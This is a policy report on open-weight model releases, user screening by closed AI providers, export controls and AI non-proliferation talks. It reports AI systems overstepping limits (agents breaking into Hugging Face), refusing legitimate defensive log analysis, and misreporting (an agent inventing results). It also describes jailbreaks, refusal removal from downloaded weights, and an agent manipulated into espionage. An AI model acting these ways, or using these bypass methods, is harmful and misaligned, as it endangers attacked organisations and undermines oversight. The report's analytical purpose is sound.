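The lag also grows between releases. A model six months behind the frontier at release is a year behind if its successor comes out six months later, and eighteen months behind if the successor takes a year. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may not do so until 2027, partly because of the American rule on renting chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases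 could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Other developers publish models in between, so the lag would probably not grow as much as one company's schedule implies.

### From a published file to a working model

Someone who has downloaded a model still needs hardware to run it on. Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, about five times as many as a one-terabyte model needs. The chips would cost $1.6 million to buy at $25,000 each, or about $3,100 a day to rent at $2 an hour each. A lone actor with the skill to set up the model could afford to rent them for a short project.

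Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes. The larger runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes, as much as a good gaming computer has. The larger one nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on a written test of laboratory knowledge, so by that narrow measure, frontier performance was available on a single rented chip almost immediately. Performance on more demanding tasks takes longer to reach small machines, and Toner's estimate of a couple of years between a world-class cluster and a laptop is a reasonable guide.

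Volunteers also shorten the wait by compressing large models, usually with some loss of quality. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes free programs that run the compressed versions on home computers. It counts more than two million public models on the website Hugging Face in 2025, many of them adapted from other people's models.

An attacker can also pay a company that hosts an open model. Commey cites UK AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated intrusion would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates exclude the attacker's labour and the cost of reaching a real target. Still, at a dollar an attempt, almost anyone could afford to try repeatedly with a model that succeeds one time in ten.

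### Safeguards after publication

Closed providers filter what customers send and receive. A downloaded model has no such filters unless the user installs them. It still has its trained refusals, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites UK AISI's finding that these can be removed quickly with little data, and that current methods of making safeguards tamper-resistant are insufficient.

The same weakness affects closed models whose providers let customers fine-tune them, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites this as a reason to think that restricting downloads misses the real problem. However, a provider that discovers a customer has trained away the refusals can close the account and delete the altered model, while nobody can do this once the customer has the weights on their own computer.

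Refusals may still deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy. Commey's baseline scenario assumes that refusals deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective, and it holds both figures constant. The deterrence probably falls over time, because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and republish it for people who lack the skill to do so.

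Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. An attacker can remove a refusal without understanding the subject, but restoring missing knowledge takes expert data that few groups have. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese developers took this approach in 2026. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, says stripping out offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but is not perfect. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, so developers can remove only so much without harming defenders. A state with its own specialists could also restore the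 removed knowledge.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer loses control over a model once it publishes the weights. The developer can delete its own copy of the weights, but other people will have downloaded and reposted them.

The developer therefore has to judge a model's dangers once, before publishing the weights, including dangers from techniques that nobody has yet invented. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic could release the model anyway and tighten its safeguards later if it had been too optimistic.

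A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo a release. Waiting has drawbacks too, but this difference gives the developer a reason to demand better evidence before publishing weights than before launching a closed service.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model measures the benefit and the harm of waiting on the same scale. If an actor finds substitutes at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Publication helps only actors who would otherwise still have no substitute, so $e^{-\lambda t}$ is also the share of the published model's usefulness that publication adds. The table gives this share at Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. He sets the rate close to zero for opportunists with no other source, and the table assumes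 0.05, which means an average wait of twenty years for a substitute.

| Years after release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 62% | 70% | 98% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 78% |

The opportunists' figures hold only if no other developer publishes a comparable model. If a rival does so after six months on average, which adds 2 to the yearly rate, the share for opportunists after one year falls from 95% to 13%. When only one developer withholds its model, it therefore gains about as much time as open models lag behind it, while withholding by all developers could gain years. Much of the disagreement about open weights arises because some people have the first situation in mind and others the second.

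Publication can also help adversaries more than defenders. In an example from Commey, adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, and publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year. He also shows that if a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, publication can help adversaries more even when they move faster than defenders and would soon have found a substitute. This might apply to a model good at designing pathogens, since defenders gain less from it than attackers do.

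Many developers now try a middle course, giving selected defenders early access and publishing later. If $\mu$ is the yearly rate at which those defenders finish deploying their protection and $\tau$ is the length of the head start in years, the chance that they finish before the public release and before an adversary finds a substitute is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

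In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time and a four-month one about half the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do no better. Hospitals and water companies that replace their equipment every ten years are closer to the second case.

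Commey then compares four policies: permanent closure, a head start followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with hardly any safeguards. In his baseline, a head start of 1.7 years scores best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, and permanent closure comes third. He warns that the ranking depends heavily on his chosen inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, permanent closure scores best in 2.5% of those where opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% of those where it is in the highest quarter.

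For mass harm, the most important input is the penalty Commey assigns to a release being irreversible. He sets it at 0.38 units for a model published with safeguards. If it were about 0.73, never publishing the model would be better than publishing it immediately, though still not better than publishing it after a head start. The model can't show which value is right, because Commey takes the harm from a catastrophe as given. Someone who thinks a published model might help kill millions of people would choose a far larger penalty than someone who thinks it will only produce more phishing emails.

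### The case for publishing

Published weights have clear benefits for people who are not attackers. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company, and researchers can study a model's workings directly. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so a downloaded model is one of the few ways most governments can have AI they control.

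American policy gave those governments another reason in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. General access to one of the two models returned on 1 July. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way, which makes publication dangerous but also valuable to a country that depends on foreign technology.

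The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis by running the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive material in-house. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. A provider could also give vetted responders an emergency mode, or lend them a self-hosted model without publishing it. Hugging Face wanted hosted services to keep their safeguards.

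Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft, IBM and CrowdStrike, makes the broader argument that security teams need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, since customers who can't download a model have to keep paying for it.

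*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions mostly shift risk elsewhere, because people who can't get an approved model will use unapproved ones, rely more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation, and each of these makes them harder to oversee. The paper's main evidence on users is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that office workers get around inconvenient rules, but it is weak evidence about whether a terrorist would find an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

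For attackers, displacement depends on what else they can download. CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, those hackers could switch to another open model about as good. If a developer withholds a model that is much better than any open one, attackers have to settle for something weaker, which is the aim of denial. The displacement argument is therefore a much stronger objection to closing a model that already has open equivalents than to withholding the first model to cross a dangerous threshold.

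### American restrictions on Chinese open models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so the United States can't control the supply by regulating its own developers. The US government supports American open-weight models, and its AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, controlled only the weights of closed models. That support conflicts with its other aim of reducing reliance on Chinese open models.

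In June 2026 a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to get American technology but would not have stopped anyone from downloading its models.

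K3's release in July revived the idea of a ban. Axios reported that the administration might prohibit advanced Chinese models, according to Sputnik's *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to portray Washington as anxious. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that by 15 October the government had imposed no general ban and put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

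The government did restrict its own use of DeepSeek. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department was concerned that sensitive data might reach China and that the models might contain malware, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

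These concerns about spying are reasonable, but the order hardly affects terrorists or criminals, who don't buy software through federal procurement. A general ban would have the same weakness. American companies, including some that use Chinese models for defence, would obey it, while an attacker could download the weights from a server abroad.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing could do more, because it has authority over the companies that publish weights. Until the autumn of 2026 it mostly encouraged them to publish. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new Chinese-led AI organisation there. But Xi also called for security and controllability in his speech, and Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided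 how to balance these with open source. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, China's standards body was already drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of certain AI tools for generating malicious code. It would also require a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any of three tests: at least $10^{26}$ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second test. Foreign customers could still use such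 a model through its developer's online service without a licence, but running it on servers abroad would require one.

The draft makes a large exception for technology already in the public domain, for example because its developer open-sourced it. For new releases, the ministries propose automatic authorisation, which the state-run Global Times describes as "immediate approval upon filing" in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*. According to Shivam, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

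If approval really is automatic, the draft would barely affect open releases. Beijing would still learn of each release beforehand, and it could later start refusing approval. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so now. Countries that rely on Chinese models could lose access to future versions, but they will keep the ones they have. Japan is one such country, where Rakuten built the country's largest model on DeepSeek-V3.

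One part of the package is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they export any technology on the proposed list, though registration is not a licence. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of such an export. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls themselves as proposed.

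Some Chinese companies became more cautious without waiting for the final rules. Alibaba's Qwen is among the most downloaded open model families in the world, but according to Ding and Anderson, the company released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August, but first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The companies may also have commercial reasons, because a company gains less from giving away a model that is good enough to sell.

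Even if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, developers elsewhere could publish comparable ones. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to build open frontier models. Because Chinese models have led the open field, a Chinese ban would probably make open models lag further behind closed ones for a while. But it would keep dangerous capabilities from lone actors and criminals only as long as American and European developers also withheld their strongest models.

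## Screening the users of closed models

Keeping a model's weights private protects people only if the developer can tell dangerous customers from ordinary ones and blocked customers can't get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

### Who the customer is and what they ask for

The simplest way to screen users is to refuse whole countries. American AI companies officially don't serve users in China, but many Chinese researchers and company experts use American models through proxies, which relay their requests through computers in other countries. The Chinese authorities have implicitly tolerated this, as MacCarthy explains in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). However, they recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing the risk of American surveillance.

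Checking individual identities is also difficult. Anthropic says that Chinese companies harvested its models' answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that can't verify its customers' nationality probably can't recognise criminals either, so it has to rely mostly on what customers ask the model to do.

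Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but a model usually has only what the user writes to go on. Someone who asks for help breaking into a network may be a criminal or a security tester working for the network's owner, and a criminal can claim to be a tester.

Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A prompt that gets past the classifiers will probably unlock something inside the margin, such as routine debugging, and leave the dangerous abilities blocked.

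Anthropic sorts these bypasses, or jailbreaks, by how much they unlock. A minor one gets into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. By the end of June 2026 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic expects people to find some eventually.

A classifier's safety margin inconveniences honest users because attackers are rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 honest ones. A developer can accept these errors when each one denies a user a single answer (Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8). But its staff can't investigate 100,000 people a day, so it needs much stronger evidence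 before it closes an account.

Monitoring supplies that evidence. The developer looks for patterns across many conversations, which requires storing them. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which caused real problems with its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Filters, monitoring and identity checks depend on one another. Suppose each malicious request has a chance $p$ of getting past the filter, and each blocked request has a chance $d$ of leading the developer to close the account. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds before losing the account with probability

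$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With invented values of 1% for $p$ and 5% for $d$, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%. If the developer never closes accounts, $d$ is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds. If $d$ is 5% but the attacker can open five accounts, the chance of success rises to 60%. A good filter therefore loses much of its value when attackers can easily open new accounts. The formula treats every attempt as independent, but in practice attackers learn from refusals and developers learn from attempts.

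### Mythos, Astra and trusted customers

A developer can also give different customers different versions of a model. In April 2026, Anthropic released the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to participants in Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme that Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes as still running. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic had reported that the model on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a chance to fix such flaws before attackers have a tool that finds them as easily.

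In June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 had Anthropic's strongest safeguards and went to everyone else.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's launch post, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

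Outsiders can also gain access through a trusted customer, much as they used a contractor's access in the April breach involving Mythos Preview. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that more than 100 American companies and agencies had access to Mythos 5 by late June 2026. If each of 100 customers independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 63%. Such an intruder is less dangerous than someone who steals the weights, because the developer can end the intruder's access once it notices.

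Under staged access, the government may also have a say in who the trusted customers are. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another developer, which it does not name, said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that some of Anthropic's competitors now let the government approve or reject the customers for their strongest models.

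### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government went further with Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the company received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence for foreign users, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Officials feared that hostile actors could use such a bypass to gain access to the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos customers.

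Anthropic disputes that the bypass did this. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the order didn't keep anyone from the capability that led to it, because the other models stayed on sale.

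Anthropic is judging its own product, and it wanted that product back on the market. It says that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the government published no criteria for its decision. There is also a reasonable case for acting first, because officials who hear of a bypass three days after launch can't know how far it reaches, and a suspension, unlike a successful attack, can be reversed. The case for the order's scope is weaker, because a temporary limit on cyber requests would have dealt with the danger while disrupting other users less.

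Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that governments and companies can use the same criteria when they disagree about one. The scale measures how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. The scale could settle such a dispute only if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

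On 26 June the government exempted selected partners and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return for the restored access, or at least alongside it, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

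### Treating access as an export

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department based the order on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials had never before used that rule to require a licence for every foreign person.

They also treated a customer's remote use of a model as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

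After the Fable case, the government also applied export rules to the remote use of rented chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 rule did this although the bureau had previously said that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

Nationality is a poor test for dangerous use. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that the order did not address American cybercriminals, while it denied the models to French and British specialists protecting critical infrastructure. A foreign criminal willing to lie about his nationality would have been easy to stop only because Anthropic blocked all users. A nationality rule would work better against a rival government's own staff, if the developer could verify their nationality, but a state-backed group can use a front company or an accomplice with the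 right passport.

### What the order did to allies

The order came days after Anthropic discussed giving Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web (2026). The agency would have been the first recipient outside the United States and Britain. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council urged European states to treat technological dependence as a priority.

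Within days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked Washington to reverse the order. They argued that it took a tool away from defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, took its place (Stan, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, 2026). Their complaint fits Commey's model, in which withholding a tool most harms defenders who have no good substitute.

Allies had little control over their access even before the order. The Commission had been pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, while OpenAI offered it a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. A smaller country with no comparable market to regulate could only request access.

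Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, which together cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. Most allies could not afford to do the same with frontier AI, so they are more likely to turn to downloadable models, many of them Chinese. That would weaken American control over who uses AI, including any future control aimed at terrorists.

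### GTG-1002 and the criminal cases

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that can write and run software with little supervision) to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. This is the best-known misuse case involving a state-backed actor.

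According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built software around the agent and tricked it into treating the attack as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. Humans stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

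GTG-1002 got past both the country rule and the refusal training. But independent analysts noted that its tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the novelty lay in how the group coordinated them at scale. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. They gained speed and volume, but there is no sign that the model gave them access they couldn't have gotten otherwise.

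Criminals have used models in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts when it discovered the operation. It also found someone selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy. This is the clearer case of uplift, because the seller apparently could not have written the working parts without the model.

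Amazon reported a larger operation in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026). A financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker exploited exposed login pages and weak passwords, and moved on when a target was well defended. An attacker who uses several services can also continue after losing an account on one of them.

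None of these attacks caused mass harm. They show that people can get past screening for theft and espionage, where most individual steps look like ordinary computer administration. Requests for help with a pathogen might be easier to recognise, since fewer people have an innocent reason to make them, but these cases don't show whether filters would catch them.

### What a blocked user does next

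A criminal who loses access can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model a few months behind. For simple attacks, an attacker loses little by using the weaker model. Kimi K3 finished the British and American testers' simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need three attempts with a model that succeeds 65% of the time and 22 with K3.

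Most criminals could afford the 19 extra attempts that a weaker model requires, at a few dollars to a few tens of dollars each. Their bigger problem is being noticed, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. An organisation that watches its network has more chances to notice 22 attempts than three, but one that doesn't is hardly any safer when a criminal switches to a weaker model.

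The difference is greater where the weaker model can't do the task at all. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in the tests on Chrome's code, so a criminal without access to Mythos or the unrestricted Astra can't make up for it by trying more often. Screening is most valuable for these abilities, until an open model acquires them.

A state has more choices, depending on its size. The table gives a rough judgement of each actor's position, assuming that developers detect the misuse.

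| Actor | Likely response to a block | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Try another provider or a small open model | May end the project if the person lacks technical skill |
| Criminal group | Buy new accounts, use several providers, download a model | Adds cost and delay, and removes the hardest attacks |
| Terrorist organisation | Try the same substitutes, usually with fewer skilled people | Potentially large if the open models lack the ability |
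| State-backed group | Use proxies, or models its sponsor supplies | Small if the sponsor is a major power |
| Smaller state | Download a model or seek another country's provider | Loses the frontier, keeps what is a few months old |
| Major power | Use its own developers' models | At most some months of capability |

China is the obvious example of the last row. If every American company had recognised and refused GTG-1002, its sponsor could have given it a Chinese model, and by mid-2026 some Chinese models could carry out a complete simulated intrusion. A state can also run its own model in secret, so blocking a group may leave defenders unable to see its operation. Anthropic learned of GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's service. Companies therefore have a reason to sometimes watch a suspicious customer before closing the account, but the customer may attack another victim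 with each extra day.

A terrorist or lone actor refused by the most careful developer will try the others, and one lenient provider may be enough. The case for a common standard among providers is therefore stronger than the case for making the best provider a little stricter. MacCarthy suggests extending such a standard to downloadable models by having hosting companies check that the models have passed safety tests. That would reach ordinary users of the large hosting sites, though a determined attacker could still get a copy elsewhere.

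### The misuse nobody sees

Published misuse reports cover only the cases that developers detect. Ten reported cases imply about twenty in total if developers detect half of all serious misuse, and about a thousand if they detect 1%. Readers can't tell the detection rate from the reports alone, and a rise in reported cases may mean more misuse or better detection.

The people caught are probably not typical of those who misuse models. A careful attacker who spreads innocent-looking requests over several providers is harder to notice than one who runs a whole extortion scheme from a single account. Reports from closed providers also miss everyone who uses a downloaded model on their own computer. They can't record people who gave up because they expected a refusal, so they may understate the benefit of screening as well as the amount of misuse.

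Developers have mixed incentives when they publish reports of misuse. A report makes the company look vigilant and, less directly, makes its model look powerful, but it also embarrasses the company for missing the misuse at first. Outsiders usually can't see the logs, so they have to rely on the developer's account of who was responsible and how much of the work the model did.

Researchers could estimate the total number of AI-assisted attacks, including undetected ones, if victims and developers compared their records. Suppose incident responders working with victims identified 20 attacks carried out through a provider's service, the provider separately identified 30, and six appeared on both lists. The provider would have found 30% of the responders' cases. If it found the same share of all attacks, the total would be about 100. This method assumes that the two groups detect attacks independently.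 Both are more likely to notice conspicuous attacks, so the true total would probably be higher.

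## Holding states responsible for what non-state actors obtain

An attacker may need only one lenient provider, and no government can set the rules for providers in another country. But rival governments can agree on rules that each enforces at home, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Neither could take away the other's weapons, but both expected to lose control over events as more states acquired them, so they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. A similar agreement on AI would leave American and Chinese developers free to compete, while both governments kept the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals.

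Commey's method of adding up yearly rates shows why the American and Chinese governments need each other's restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability would reach the public through an American release at a rate of 1 per year, through a Chinese release at the same rate, and through a release from anywhere else at 0.25 per year. If nobody holds back, the average wait is a little over five months. If only American developers hold back, the wait is just under ten months, a gain of about four months. If Chinese developers hold back too, it is four years, a further gain of more than three years. The gains are the same if Chinese developers hold back first, so each government has a strong reason to want the other's restraint and a weak reason to go first.

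### What Resolution 1540 requires

The closest existing model for such a bargain is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, soon after Khan's network came to light. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it issue binding orders, so the resolution applies to every UN member, including those that never signed a weapons treaty. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

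A government must not give any support to non-state actors who try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, move or use these weapons, and the laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. It must also control related materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing its borders against smugglers and brokers, and regulating exports and transit, including their financing and transport.

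Before 2004, a government could respond to complaints about a private dealer by saying he had broken no local law. Under Resolution 1540, the lack of a law against such dealing is itself a violation, whether or not the government knew about the dealer.

The resolution asked each state to report within six months on what it had done or planned to do. A committee of the Security Council's members collects the reports. A small group of experts helps the committee fill in a standard checklist for each state, using those reports and public records. The committee also puts states that need help in touch with states that offer it. Its current mandate runs until November 2032.

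This system mostly measures paperwork, so a law can count on the checklist even if no prosecutor ever uses it. The committee has no inspectors, visits a country only by invitation and imposes no sanctions. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures but does not define them, so each government judges its own measures. More than a decade after the deadline, over a dozen states had still not sent a first report. Several governments also objected in 2004 that fifteen Council members were legislating for the whole world, and any AI version would face the same objection.

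Resolution 1540 already covers part of the AI problem. It requires governments to outlaw terrorists' attempts to make biological weapons, whether the terrorists get help from a person or a chatbot. The resolution's export duties also cover technology for designing such weapons if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list names that technology. A state that put certain model weights on its control list, as China's draft export rules would, could argue that the duties apply to those weights. But the resolution doesn't cover cyberattacks, even those that could kill many people.

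An AI version would burden states very unevenly. A duty to guard dangerous weights would fall mainly on the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI compute and nearly all the leading models. It makes sense for these two to agree first, but their agreement wouldn't be enough, because many more countries have companies that host models or rent out chips.

### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing had already held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it achieved nothing of substance, according to Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to Chan's collection. Later that year the two presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

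In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced new talks with China. According to Semafor, he told CNBC that they would develop best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to use the talks to steal intellectual property.

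The first round took place in September within the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

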